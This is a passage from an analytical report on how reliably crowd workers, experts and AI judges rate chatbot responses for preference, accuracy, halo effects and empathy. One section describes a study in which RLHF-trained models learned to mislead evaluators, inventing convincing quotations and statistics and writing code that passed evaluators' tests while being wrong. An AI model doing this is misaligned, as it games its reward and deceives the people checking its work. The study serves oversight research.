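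This is good evidence for asking about helpfulness and safety separately, but not for scoring them on a scale, since the raters compared responses in all three cases. Separate questions probably help because helpfulness and safety often conflict. When someone asks for dangerous instructions, a full answer is more helpful but less safe than a refusal, so a rater who must give a single verdict has to weigh helpfulness against safety. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) also uses separate datasets for helpfulness and harmlessness, and discusses the tension between them.

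HelpSteer2 contains few conflicts of this kind. Zhang and colleagues sorted samples of strong disagreements from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 by cause. In MultiPref, safety contributed to 16% of the disagreements, and another 20% were about which of two refusals was better. Neither cause appeared in the HelpSteer2 sample. This difference may explain why splitting the question increased agreement in *Safe RLHF* but not for helpfulness or correctness in HelpSteer2.

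Many of the other disagreements came from taste. Different preferences for length or detail contributed to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while errors in a response contributed to only 14% and 24%. Some prompts were also ambiguous. For example, one asked the chatbot to pretend to be a database server, and the two responses reflected different interpretations of the request. The percentages are approximate because the three researchers who classified the causes agreed only moderately (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58).

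Raters can disagree with each other even if each of them is consistent. For example, a rater who always prefers short answers might give the same preferences a month later. None of these datasets had people repeat their ratings, so they can't show how consistent each rater was. Initial agreement on verbosity in HelpSteer2 was only 0.342, even though asking how verbose a response is, instead of whether the rater likes its length, should remove the effect of taste. Taste may still affect the ratings because a rater who wants a one-line answer may call three paragraphs very verbose when someone who wants a full explanation would find them about right.

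### Preference agreement since 2020

Researchers found considerable disagreement about preferences before chatbots became popular. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), raters compared two summaries of the same text and agreed with each other 72% of the time. Their agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65% for the weakest raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85% on the easiest comparisons. Taking a majority vote of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but excluding raters with low agreement rates didn't help.

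The figures in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* are similar. The contractors whose rankings trained InstructGPT agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, which hadn't taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so screening for sensitivity to harmful outputs evidently didn't make people's preferences more alike. The paper also cites the earlier work on summaries, where researchers who knew the task thoroughly agreed with each other about 73% of the time, no more often than the people they had hired.

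Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a much higher weighted kappa, 0.890, in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions contributed, and raters for scientific and technical prompts needed a relevant degree. But the researchers again kept only the three most similar preferences for each pair of responses, and excluded pairs where even those differed too much. Kappa was 0.894 for raters with degrees on the technical prompts and 0.896 for general raters on everyday ones. This is weak evidence about the value of expertise, because the two groups judged different prompts and the filter removed most of the disagreement in both.

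The table compares these results. The kappas marked "about" are estimates from percent agreement, assuming raters chose each response half the time.

| Preference judgement | Discarded ratings for disagreement? | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Better of two summaries (2020) | None reported | 72%, kappa about 0.44 |
| InstructGPT, training contractors (2022) | None reported | 72.6%, kappa about 0.45 |
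| InstructGPT, second group (2022) | None reported | 77.3%, kappa about 0.55 |
| Safe RLHF, overall preference (2023) | None reported | 61.65%, kappa about 0.23 |
| HelpSteer2 preferences (2024) | No | Weighted kappa 0.489 |
| HelpSteer2 preferences, selected (2024) | Yes, and pairs with no clear winner | Weighted kappa 0.878 |
| MultiPref (2025 analysis) | No | Weighted kappa 0.268 |
| HelpSteer3 preferences, selected (2025) | Yes | Weighted kappa 0.890 |

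The coefficients differ too much for a strict ranking, but the only figures above 0.6 come from datasets that discarded disagreements. There's no sign that people have become more consistent since 2020, although range restriction could hide an improvement.

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a better check that avoids the circularity, testing whether raters' preferences in HelpSteer3 predict a held-out rater's judgement. The held-out rater agreed with the others 3.65 percentage points more often when the others' preferences were strong than when they were weak. So a "much better" rating helps predict what another person will think, but only a little. The paper also compares the final labels with the judgements that produced them. Agreement there is 100% whenever there was a clear winner, and the paper rightly doesn't count this as evidence.

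### The halo effect

Even if attribute ratings aren't more consistent than overall preferences, they might still be worth collecting for the extra information, unless the halo effect makes them all reflect one overall impression. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described this effect in 1920, after finding that army officers' ratings of their men's physique, intelligence, leadership and character were too closely correlated to be independent judgements.

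A later, broader definition, also given in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), counts any correlation between the ratings of two independent attributes as halo. This definition is easy to apply but only works if the attributes really are independent. Correctness and helpfulness, for example, are not, because how helpful an answer is depends partly on whether it is correct.

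In HelpSteer2, correctness and helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.943, which means they shared 89% of their variance. The correlation was lower in the original HelpSteer, at 0.8525, but correctness alone still explained 72.7% of the variation in helpfulness. Wang and colleagues found that correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity together explained 73.0%, so the last three added almost nothing.

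The 0.943 may mean that correctness really does determine helpfulness, which is the view Wang and colleagues favour. They point out that the newer responses came from stronger models and were nearly all coherent, so good responses differed from bad ones mainly in factual accuracy. The 0.943 could also reflect a halo effect, in which raters base both scores on the same general impression.

The correlation between correctness and helpfulness may have risen from 0.85 in HelpSteer to 0.94 in HelpSteer2 because the newer dataset combines several people's scores, which reduces random error, and its responses vary more in quality. Either change can raise a correlation. The two attributes' definitions also overlap. HelpSteer's guidelines define correctness as including all the relevant facts without errors, so an answer that leaves out something important is both less correct and less helpful. Empathy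 scales overlap in a similar way, and psychiatrists' ratings of different kinds of harm can also rise and fall together.

Raw correlations between trait scores can be misleading. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), trained human raters' scores for different traits of the same student essays correlated at 0.54 to 0.74, mostly because good writers were good at several things. After a statistical model removed the effects of essay quality and rater strictness, the remaining correlation, or residual halo, was 0.00 to 0.26. But when the study modeled the human scores jointly with scores from AI judges, the same raters' residual halo was 0.36 to 0.59. Halo estimates therefore depend heavily on the method, and comparing them across studies is pointless.

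Attribute ratings aren't necessarily better when they are uncorrelated. In *Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025), human reviewers' scores on several aspects of 200 pieces of feedback for students tended to rise and fall together, while a language model's scores for 2,000 pieces were mostly unrelated to one another. Perhaps the humans let one aspect influence another, or perhaps good feedback tends to be good in several ways and the model missed this.

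### Comparing one rater with another

If several people rate each response, a more direct test is to compare two correlations. The first is between correctness and helpfulness scores from the same rater. The second is between one rater's correctness score and another rater's helpfulness score for the same response. A rater's personal impression of the response can raise the first correlation but not the second.

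Suppose half the variance in every score comes from the response and half from the rater's own errors. If correctness and helpfulness always go together, and a rater's errors on the two are unrelated, the correlation between the scores is 0.5, whether one rater gives both scores or two raters give one each. If the two attributes are instead unrelated, but a rater's liking for a response raises or lowers both scores equally, the correlation is still 0.5 within one rater but 0 across raters. Real data will usually fall between these cases.

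Zhang and colleagues released the individual annotations behind HelpSteer2, the kind of data this test needs, but the published averages already allow a rough version. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a kappa of 0.79 for single raters gives the average of three a reliability of about 0.92. If separate panels of three had rated correctness and helpfulness, their averages should correlate at no more than about 0.92, even if the two attributes were identical. The actual correlation was 0.943. The excess is small, but selection had inflated the 0.79, so the real ceiling is probably lower. At least some of the correlation therefore seems to come from errors that raters carried over from one score to the other.

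Errors can carry over from one attribute to another without a halo effect. A rater who wrongly believes that the size of a gallstone doesn't matter will give the answer a high score for correctness and, reasonably, for helpfulness too. Both scores are too high because of the mistaken belief, not the rater's general impression of the answer. A high correlation between scores within raters and a low one across raters therefore shows only that the raters' errors are linked.

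The test also misses any halo effect that all raters share. If a warm tone leads all of them to give higher correctness scores, one rater's correctness score will still predict another's helpfulness score, and the correlation will look like a real connection between the attributes.

An experiment can deal with both problems. Researchers could give one group of raters the gallstone answer as written and another group the same facts without the sympathetic opening, then ask both groups to rate only accuracy. Any difference in the average scores would be due to the tone. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* uses this design on language models, which rate one property of an item with or without a flattering or unflattering description of an unrelated property. Crowd raters in Hosking and colleagues' study missed more factual errors in assertive responses, which is consistent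 with a shared halo.

### Predicting a preference from its parts

The MultiPref raters also compared each pair of responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) used these three judgements to predict each rater's overall preference. They predicted that a rater would prefer a response if the rater had judged it better on at least one attribute and worse on none. They made no prediction if each response was better on some attribute, or if the two were equal on all three.

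When the rule used the rater's own judgements, it was wrong in 16 (0.6%) of the 2,707 cases in which the rater had a clear preference. Pan and colleagues then replaced the rater's judgements of the three attributes with the average of the other three raters' judgements, and the rule was wrong in 780 (28.8%) of the same cases.

Averaging the other raters' judgements did not cause the higher error rate. In a second comparison, over 2,175 cases, the researchers used the judgements of only one other rater, picked without regard to the answers. The error rate was 29.9%, against 0.55% with the rater's own judgements. The average of three other raters gave 27.1%, a difference from the single rater small enough to be due to chance. The result didn't depend on a few unusual raters either, since over all the evaluation data, the raters' own judgements worked better for 73 of the 80 raters and equally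 well for the other seven.

Guessing would be wrong about half the time, so other people's attribute judgements do contain useful information. But most of the predictive power of a rater's own judgements was specific to that rater. A halo effect would explain this, if raters decide which response is better and then fill in the attributes to match. Honest disagreement would explain it too, if raters have different ideas of what is helpful and each prefers the response they find more helpful. Helpfulness is also so close in meaning to overall quality that a rater would have little reason to judge the two differently.

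The result is more informative about the argument for attribute ratings, which is that people agree on the attributes and differ mainly in how they weigh them. The rule makes a prediction only when no attribute points the other way, so weights can't affect its predictions. If the raters had agreed on the attributes, swapping one person's judgements for another's would have made no difference, so the extra errors must come from disagreement about them. In these cases, splitting the preference into three questions didn't get rid of the disagreement.

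With the rater's own judgements, the rule could make a prediction for 69.5% of the 4,847 decisions in the main analysis. Pan and colleagues also examined HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compared chatbots on task performance, communication style, smoothness of interaction and trustworthiness. There, the rule could make a prediction for 78% of decisions. When those raters had a clear overall preference, its predictions were wrong only 0.9% of the time. Even when three attributes favoured one chatbot and the fourth favoured the other, predicting that the rater would prefer the first was wrong only 3.9% of the time.

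The weight a rater gives each attribute matters more when the attributes in MultiPref conflict. Pan and colleagues tried to infer these weights from up to four earlier conflicts that the same rater had resolved. They could then make 110 new predictions, and of the 106 where the rater had a clear preference, 16 (about 15%) were wrong. A developer who wants to know whether someone would accept a less truthful answer for a more helpful one may therefore still need to ask for an overall preference, even after collecting that person's attribute ratings.

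## Can raters tell whether a response is accurate?

To score the gallstone answer correctly for accuracy, a rater has to notice that the sentence about size could be wrong, know or find out that it is false, and decide how much one false sentence should lower the score. A rater can go wrong at any of these steps, and the score doesn't show which.

Crowd raters tend to fail at the first step, noticing a doubtful claim, because a lay reader can't tell from a fluent answer which sentence to doubt. A gastroenterologist would probably question the sentence about size, though she might miss a false statement about tax law. Finding out whether a claim is true takes knowledge or a search, and raters who are paid by the task earn less per hour if they search. Experts are clearly better at noticing doubtful claims and knowing whether they are true, but they have much less of an advantage in judging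 how much an error matters, which depends more on the rubric. The HelpSteer2 raters' modest agreement on correctness before selection (0.47) could reflect trouble with any of these three steps.

### Confident wording

Hosking and colleagues found that factual errors lowered overall scores much less than refusals did, perhaps partly because nobody had asked the raters to look for errors. A second group went through the list of error types before giving an overall score, and their scores tracked the errors more closely for almost every type.

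Even raters who are looking for factual errors miss many of them. In their second experiment, Hosking and colleagues collected 1,500 responses from five models, adding a hidden instruction to most of the prompts. The instruction told the model to sound cautious and unfamiliar with the topic, to sound authoritative and persuasive, to use simple language, or to use complex language. Crowd raters checked the responses for errors and were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also labelled a sample themselves. The table shows the share of responses, excluding refusals, in which each group reported a factual error.

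| Instruction to the model | Crowd raters | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The crowd reported more than half as many errors as the researchers did in cautious responses, about a fifth as many in ordinary ones, and less than a tenth as many in authoritative ones. The researchers' labels show no sign that telling the model to sound authoritative reduced its errors, but a developer relying on the crowd's figures would conclude that it had halved them.

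The researchers' percentages come from about 50 to 60 responses each, so 24.6% is around 14 responses and 12.5% is around 6. These counts are too small to be sure that authoritative responses really contained more errors than cautious ones. The cautious responses also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims to get wrong, so the instruction changed more than tone. But the crowd and the researchers disagreed too much on authoritative responses for the small sample to explain the difference.

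Some of that gap may come from how Hosking and colleagues combined the raters' answers. In their first experiment, they took the most common answer among four raters. If they did the same here, an error that only one of the four caught would not have appeared in the crowd's figures.

The typical rater also must have spent less than three minutes checking each pair of responses for seven types of error, since raters received £0.60 per pair and median pay was over £13 an hour. In that time, a rater could probably look up no more than one or two facts.

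Crowd raters can also report factual errors that aren't there. As a quality check, Hosking and colleagues included some responses that a model had written for an unrelated request. These responses were irrelevant but no more likely to be false, and the researchers had told raters to judge facts regardless of the request. Raters still reported more factual errors in them. This looks like a halo effect, in which a bad overall impression of a response leads raters to judge it inaccurate.

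### Checking a summary against its source

Summaries are a useful test case because raters can check them against the source text without outside knowledge. For *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), 16 models summarized 100 news articles, and five crowd raters and three experts scored each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Consistency meant that the article supported every statement in the summary. The crowd raters came from Amazon Mechanical Turk and had completed at least 10,000 approved tasks. The experts had written academic papers or a thesis on summarization, so they were experts in summarization rather than in the news.

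The experts' and crowd raters' average scores had a correlation close to zero. One summary of a story about a palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover described the incident as "caught on a manhole cover". The experts gave it 2.0 for consistency and the crowd gave it 3.4. Another summary got the facts right but repeated words and phrases. The experts gave it 5.0 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency, while the crowd gave it 3.2 and 2.8. Fabbri and colleagues think the crowd raters mistook the repetition for a factual problem.

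The crowd raters agreed with one another fairly well, so they weren't clicking at random. Their alpha was 0.49, higher than the experts' 0.41 in the first round of rating, and by the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of five such raters would have a reliability of about 0.83. But the experts were scoring something else. Fabbri and colleagues suspect a halo effect here too, because the crowd's scores followed much the same pattern on all four attributes.

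A correlation of zero is still surprisingly low, since some of these summaries are obviously garbled. Range restriction probably contributed, at least for consistency, where the experts gave most of the models an average above 4.6. The experts' agreement rose to an alpha of 0.71 in a second round, but only after they had reviewed their largest disagreements while seeing each other's scores. Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge that this could have pulled the scores towards the average.

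Other researchers had similar trouble with crowd raters. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019) reports that crowdsourced labels were too unreliable to use, so the researchers labelled the sentences themselves. It cites earlier work in which kappa for factual consistency reached 0.75 only with 12 annotations per example. *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Tang, Fabbri and colleagues, 2021) found that the reliability of crowd scores depended heavily on the dataset and task design, so the *SummEval* result may not hold for all crowd ratings.

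This suggests that a lack of knowledge isn't the only problem. These crowd raters had the article in front of them, but many didn't compare it closely with the summary or didn't judge consistency separately from the other attributes.

### Looking the facts up

Most chatbot answers don't come with a source text, so the rater has to find one. In *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness* (2021), Soprano, Roitero and colleagues studied crowd raters who had to search for evidence. The raters judged 180 statements by American and Australian politicians, rather than AI responses, and professional fact-checkers had already given verdicts on these statements. Ten raters judged each statement. Raters had to use a search engine that excluded the fact-checkers' sites and give the URL of the page they relied on.

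Soprano and colleagues thought a single scale from false to true was too crude, since a statement can be correct but cherry-picked, or roughly right but vague. So besides overall truthfulness, raters scored seven dimensions: correctness, neutrality, comprehensibility, precision, completeness, the speaker's trustworthiness, and informativeness. They rated each on a five-point scale from "completely disagree" to "completely agree".

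Individual raters barely agreed with each other, with alpha between 0.02 and 0.08 across the dimensions. They also tended to agree with the statements, including the false ones. But the average rating from ten raters rose with the fact-checkers' verdict, from the falsest statements to the truest. This is compatible with the low agreement between individuals. If we treat alpha as the reliability of one rater, the average of ten would have a reliability of roughly 0.17 to 0.47, which is enough to produce a trend across 180 statements but not enough to trust the crowd's rating of any one statement. Soprano and colleagues are describing this trend when they call the crowd's assessments reliable.

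They then tried to match the fact-checkers more closely by combining the seven dimensions into one score, with more weight on the dimensions that best predicted the fact-checkers' verdicts. They calculated the weights from those same verdicts, which wouldn't be available in practice when a crowd is asked to judge. Even with this advantage, the combined score matched the fact-checkers no better than the rating of overall truthfulness alone. Giving more weight to raters who did well on a short reasoning test didn't help either.

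This is probably because raters made up their minds during the search. They spent an average of 85 seconds on overall truthfulness, including the search, and less than 10 seconds on each of the other dimensions. The seven extra scores were therefore probably reactions to the same evidence. If the search had turned up a misleading page, or the rater had misread a good one, no weighting of the scores could correct the error.

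The separate scores may still help explain what is wrong with a statement. Soprano and colleagues showed that the dimensions measured partly different things, but they had expert verdicts only for overall truthfulness. Their data therefore can't show whether a rater who called a statement imprecise was right.

The raters' searches may have been more useful than their scores for predicting whether a statement was accurate. A machine-learning model that used the scores together with the text of each search and its chosen page predicted the exact verdict on a six-level scale 55.6% of the time, against 16.7% for guessing, and it relied most on the text. The 55.6% figure is probably too high, though. Each training example was one rater's judgement, and ten raters judged every statement, so unless the researchers kept all ten judgements in either the training set or the test set, the model could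 have been tested on statements it was trained on.

### Three minutes to check an answer

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how training a model to win approval affects raters' accuracy. They applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward-model training described earlier, to two small models, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote computer programs.

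For the passages, 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, saw a question, two possible answers, and the model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could check the passage. For the programs, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct decisions. Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the question-answering model, one rewarded according to earlier judgements of the same task and the other according to the public's general preferences between chatbots.

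| Task | Evaluators' decisions that were wrong, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from the same task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

RLHF hardly changed how often the models were right, but evaluators approved their outputs more often. With two answers to choose from, guessing would be wrong half the time, so evaluators who read the model's argument did worse than chance, with an error rate of 58.5%. They were no less careful after RLHF. They used the full three minutes both before and after, and with the programs they spent slightly longer and wrote more tests after RLHF.

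After RLHF, the models' errors were harder to catch with the kinds of checks people can make in a few minutes. The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but the later inventions were more convincing and in one case included made-up quotations and statistics. To check them, evaluators had to search a passage of about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words), which few people can read in three minutes. Some of the wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one example, the program written after RLHF passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the dataset's tests, while the program written before RLHF passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests but failed the evaluator's first one.

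When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for being correct, it misled evaluators far less often, which suggests that the imperfect reward was the cause. The programming result is a little less direct than the others because the researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model. Instead, they rewarded the model for programs that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset, to imitate how the students checked them.

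The models are old and small, and the study tested only these two tasks. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the model being weak. If developers train models on quick judgements, the errors that remain are likely to be the ones quick judgements miss, so accuracy ratings could become less valid over time even if the raters get no worse.

Lack of knowledge can't have been the main obstacle in the passage task. Panels of three to five people produced the correct answers by reading the same passages without a time limit, so ordinary readers could evidently answer the questions given enough time. The programmers were fooled even though they had relevant knowledge.

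### Do experts solve the problem?

Experts seem to pay more attention to accuracy. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023), Xu, Song and colleagues hired 13 people with degrees in biology, physics, chemistry, economics, law, computing or history. Each expert compared pairs of long answers to questions in their own field and explained the choice in a paragraph. One biology expert rejected an answer because it implied that blood thinners break up clots, which they don't.

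Xu and colleagues then compared 50 of these explanations with 50 written by crowd raters for an earlier project, WebGPT. The experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 of theirs, and the crowd raters in 20. Completeness decided the choice in 12 of the experts' explanations and 6 of the crowd's. The crowd raters cared more about conciseness and specific detail, which anyone can judge. But both groups most often based their choice on how easy the answer was to understand.

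Xu and colleagues conclude that experts are better judges of factuality. That is very likely true, but how often people mention accuracy doesn't show how often they are right about it. Nobody checked the experts' claims against an independent standard. The two groups also judged different questions, and the experts' explanations were about three times as long, which gave them more room to mention any topic, including accuracy.

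The experts often disagreed about which answer was better. Fleiss' kappa ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history, with only two or three experts in each field where it could be calculated. These values measure agreement on preferences, so some of the disagreement is about how much accuracy matters compared with clarity or completeness.

Hiring someone who is supposed to be qualified doesn't guarantee usable ratings. *Generating (Factual?) Narrative Summaries of RCTs* (2020) recruited candidates on the freelance platform Upwork to judge summaries of medical trials, and compared their ratings with those of a doctor on the research team. Only one candidate, also a doctor, was reliable enough to keep. That candidate's weighted kappa with the team's doctor was 0.535 for factuality, which the paper describes as the hardest thing to rate.

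### Physicians and HealthBench

HealthBench, a large test of medical answers that OpenAI released in 2025, provides much better evidence on expert agreement. Physicians decided whether a response met a written criterion, such as telling the user to seek emergency care when needed. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalysed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians. Each case paired one response with one criterion, and nearly every case was judged by exactly two physicians.

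The physicians disagreed with each other in 22.5% of cases. Since 77% of all decisions were "met", two physicians choosing "met" at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time. By a rough calculation, kappa is therefore about 0.36, which is low for qualified people answering a yes-or-no question about a written criterion.

HealthBench clearly measures much more than accuracy, so the physicians' disagreements, which occurred in more than a fifth of cases, weren't all about medical facts. A set of three AI models classed about 70% of the criteria as calling mainly for a value judgement about what a good response should do, though the models didn't agree closely on this classification.

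Removing a few bad raters wouldn't reduce disagreement much. Differences in how strict the physicians were explained only 2.4% of the variation in their decisions, and dropping the seven most unusual physicians reduced the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points. Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians agreed more within their own specialty, but they had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had graded, so they could have missed a real effect.

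After accounting for the physician and the criterion, 81.8% of the variation remained. Borgohain and Mariathas treat this remainder as noise in the physicians' judgements of particular cases, which seems too pessimistic. Their model has no term for real differences between responses, so the remainder also includes cases where one response clearly met a criterion and another clearly didn't. Calculated from the disagreement rate, the share of the total variation due to disagreement between physicians is still large, at somewhat more than 60%.

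Missing information was the clearest identifiable cause of disagreement. Another group of physicians had already sorted some of the users' questions by what kind of uncertainty, if any, they involved. Graders disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the question was ambiguous or left out something important, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty and 13.4% where medicine itself had no settled answer. Perhaps physicians can easily agree that a response should admit that nobody knows, whereas a gap in the question lets each of them imagine a different patient. The woman with the gallstone doesn't give her age or say whether she is fit for surgery, so two surgeons could assume different details and score the response differently without disagreeing about any fact.

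These categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Some of the rest may come from individual physicians grading inconsistently. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists read the same breast biopsies twice and, for one borderline diagnosis, matched their own earlier reading only 53% of the time. No HealthBench physician graded the same case twice, so we don't know how consistent they were.

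Even if physicians agreed, they could still be wrong. *GAPS* (2025), which proposes a rival test, objects that HealthBench's criteria have no formal link to medical evidence. Two physicians could agree that a response meets a criterion that current guidelines don't support.

Researchers are already using the criteria without new human raters. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to apply 41,180 criteria to 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. It also compared GPT-4.1's decisions with a sample of the physicians' decisions, though GPT-4.1 isn't necessarily wrong when it disagrees with one physician.

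### Knowledge, time, sources and length

Experts usually have better working conditions than crowd raters as well as more knowledge, so some of the difference between their judgments may come from having more time. Xu and colleagues' experts reported spending 15 to 30 minutes on a pair of answers, at least five times as long as Hosking and colleagues' crowd raters typically spent, although the experts also had to write a paragraph.

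Researchers could separate the two by giving crowd raters and experts the same responses, letting half of each group spend three minutes and the other half thirty, and comparing everyone's judgments with answers established independently. They could vary access to sources in the same way. My guess is that time and sources help crowd raters a lot with claims that have a clear answer on a reliable page, and much less with the gallstone answer, where the rater has to suspect the sentence about size before thinking to look it up.

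Asking raters to mark the sentence they think is wrong would also help, because it would show whether they had found the real error or given a low score for some other reason.

Length matters partly because every additional claim is another chance for an error. Suppose 3% of a model's claims are false, and errors are independent. A response with 5 claims has a 14% chance of containing at least one error, and a response with 30 claims has a 60% chance. Raters asked whether a response contains any factual error should therefore usually answer "yes" for the longer one, even though the model is equally accurate per claim. But a rater with three minutes has 36 seconds to check each claim in the short response and only 6 in the long one, so raters are least able to check the responses most likely to contain an error. This applies as much to experts, such as gastroenterologists, as to crowd raters.

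## Can raters judge tone and empathy?

A rater can look up the gallstone answer's claim about size, but she can't look up whether "That must have been unsettling to hear" is warm or just polite. She has to apply a definition of warmth or guess how the woman with the gallstone would feel on reading it, and the two standards can give different scores. But raters can judge tone from the text alone, without medical knowledge, so one might expect crowd raters to do better on tone than on accuracy.

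Crowd raters judge some kinds of tone well. In *Coding Psychological Constructs in Text Using Mechanical Turk*, their scores for emotional tone reached an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.95 and matched experts' scores at 0.88. Their ratings of single feelings were less consistent, with an ICC of 0.48 for "strong". These coefficients may describe the average of several raters, in which case individuals agreed less. Judging whether a text sounds happy or sad is also simpler than judging whether a reply to an unhappy person is kind.

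### Twenty-one questions about empathy

Kumar and colleagues (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) compared crowd raters, experts and language models on 200 text conversations in which one party describes a problem and the other offers support. People wrote all the supportive replies, so the results may not apply to chatbots. Chatbots' replies are probably more uniformly polite, so raters would have to agree on smaller differences.

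The conversations came from four datasets, each with its own rating scheme, for a total of 21 questions. Empathetic Dialogues covers empathy, relevance and fluency in general terms. EPITOME measures how strongly a reply expresses warmth, explores the other person's feelings, and communicates an understanding of them. Perceived Empathy has nine questions, most about how the reply would make the other person feel. Lend an Ear covers six behaviours, including faults such as dismissing the person's emotions.

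The experts in Kumar and colleagues' study were three of its authors: two senior communications professors and a junior scholar who had trained with one of them. They answered the same questions as the crowd, on the same scales, after only a brief overview and no calibration. Kumar and colleagues therefore regard the experts' agreement as a lower bound on what experts could achieve. They cite trained raters who reached an alpha of 0.73 with another empathy scheme.

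Pairs of experts agreed with each other at a median weighted kappa of 0.58 across the 21 questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the experts' median rating at 0.60, and the crowd's average agreed with it at 0.33. The paper's discussion section gives the crowd's figure as 0.20, but its results section and the kappas for the individual questions support 0.33.

The 0.60 doesn't mean that the model was as good as an expert. The median of three experts is a steadier target than one expert, so it is easier to agree with. Suppose the experts are equally consistent, make independent errors, and agree with each other at a kappa of R. If we use their average in place of their median for simplicity, a fourth expert of the same quality should agree with it at about:

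expected κ = 3R / (2 + R)

When R is 0.58, this is 0.67. Gemini came close to that, while the crowd reached only half of it.

Gemini's prompt contained several pages of advice on empathic listening and three example conversations with the experts' scores. Kumar and colleagues didn't give crowd raters the same material, so the comparison can't show how much of Gemini's advantage came from the instructions. They cite evidence that crowd raters tend not to read complex guidelines.

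### Asking questions and showing understanding

The experts agreed most about behaviour they could point to in the text, such as asking a question or giving advice, and less about whether a reply showed understanding. The table gives weighted kappas for ten of the 21 questions.

| What the raters judged | Between experts | Crowd and experts | Gemini and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives practical advice | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
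| Explores the person's feelings | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Shifts the focus to the supporter | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Encourages the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Gives unsolicited advice | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Expresses warmth or concern | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Dismisses emotions | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Shows understanding by paraphrasing | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| Validates emotions | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
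| Communicates understanding | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.59 |

Kumar and colleagues explain the pattern by pointing out that raters can't observe intentions in a transcript, so they are likely to guess when a question depends on intentions. A rater can check whether the gallstone answer contains a question mark, but has to infer whether the chatbot's opening sentence shows understanding.

The experts nevertheless agreed fairly well on some questions about inferred feelings, with kappas of 0.60 for whether a reply would make the person feel understood and 0.65 for whether it would make them feel validated. Both questions belong to the Perceived Empathy scheme. For eight of its nine questions, an expert's answers to the other questions predicted more than 90% of the variation. The experts may have agreed about how kind each reply was and given much the same judgement on all nine questions. This overlap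 could be a halo effect, or the questions may mean nearly the same thing.

Research on psychotherapy sessions also complicates the explanation. In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments*, a language model agreed with human raters slightly better on interpretation (an ICC of 0.749) than on exploration (0.732). The human raters agreed with each other least on emotional reactions and reflection. EPITOME also uses the term "interpretations", for communicating understanding, and Kumar and colleagues' experts agreed less on that than on any other question except fluency. Raters can evidently agree about an inferred quality if they share a clear idea of what counts as an example.

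The best comparison for chatbots' replies comes from *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, in which the same five raters scored 252 answers about diabetic kidney disease on several attributes. A single rater's ICC was 0.552 for empathy, 0.647 for accuracy, and between 0.841 and 0.855 for three standard instruments that measure the quality of health information. Empathy had the lowest ICC of all the attributes, though range restriction could explain this if the answers differed less in empathy than in the other attributes. Averaging the five raters' scores raised the ICC for empathy to 0.860, which is high enough to compare chatbots.

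### Why crowd raters give higher scores

The crowd's average score was higher than the experts' on 18 of Kumar and colleagues' 21 questions. On EPITOME's question about communicating understanding, for example, the crowd gave the top score to 50% of conversations, while the experts gave it to 20%. In one conversation, the supporter asked whether there was anyone in the person's life they could reach out to. The crowd rater considered this a strong attempt to explore the person's feelings, but the experts considered it weak, partly because it pushed the work of supporting the person onto somebody else.

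Some of the crowd's low agreement with the experts comes from this generosity, which weighted kappa counts as disagreement. A developer could correct a constant gap by subtracting it from every score. But crowd raters also interpreted the same reply differently. When one supporter answered a complaint with "Yea, we all wish things were different", the experts called it dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everyone has. One crowd rater agreed, but three others thought the reply validated the person's emotions, encouraged them to say more, or showed understanding.

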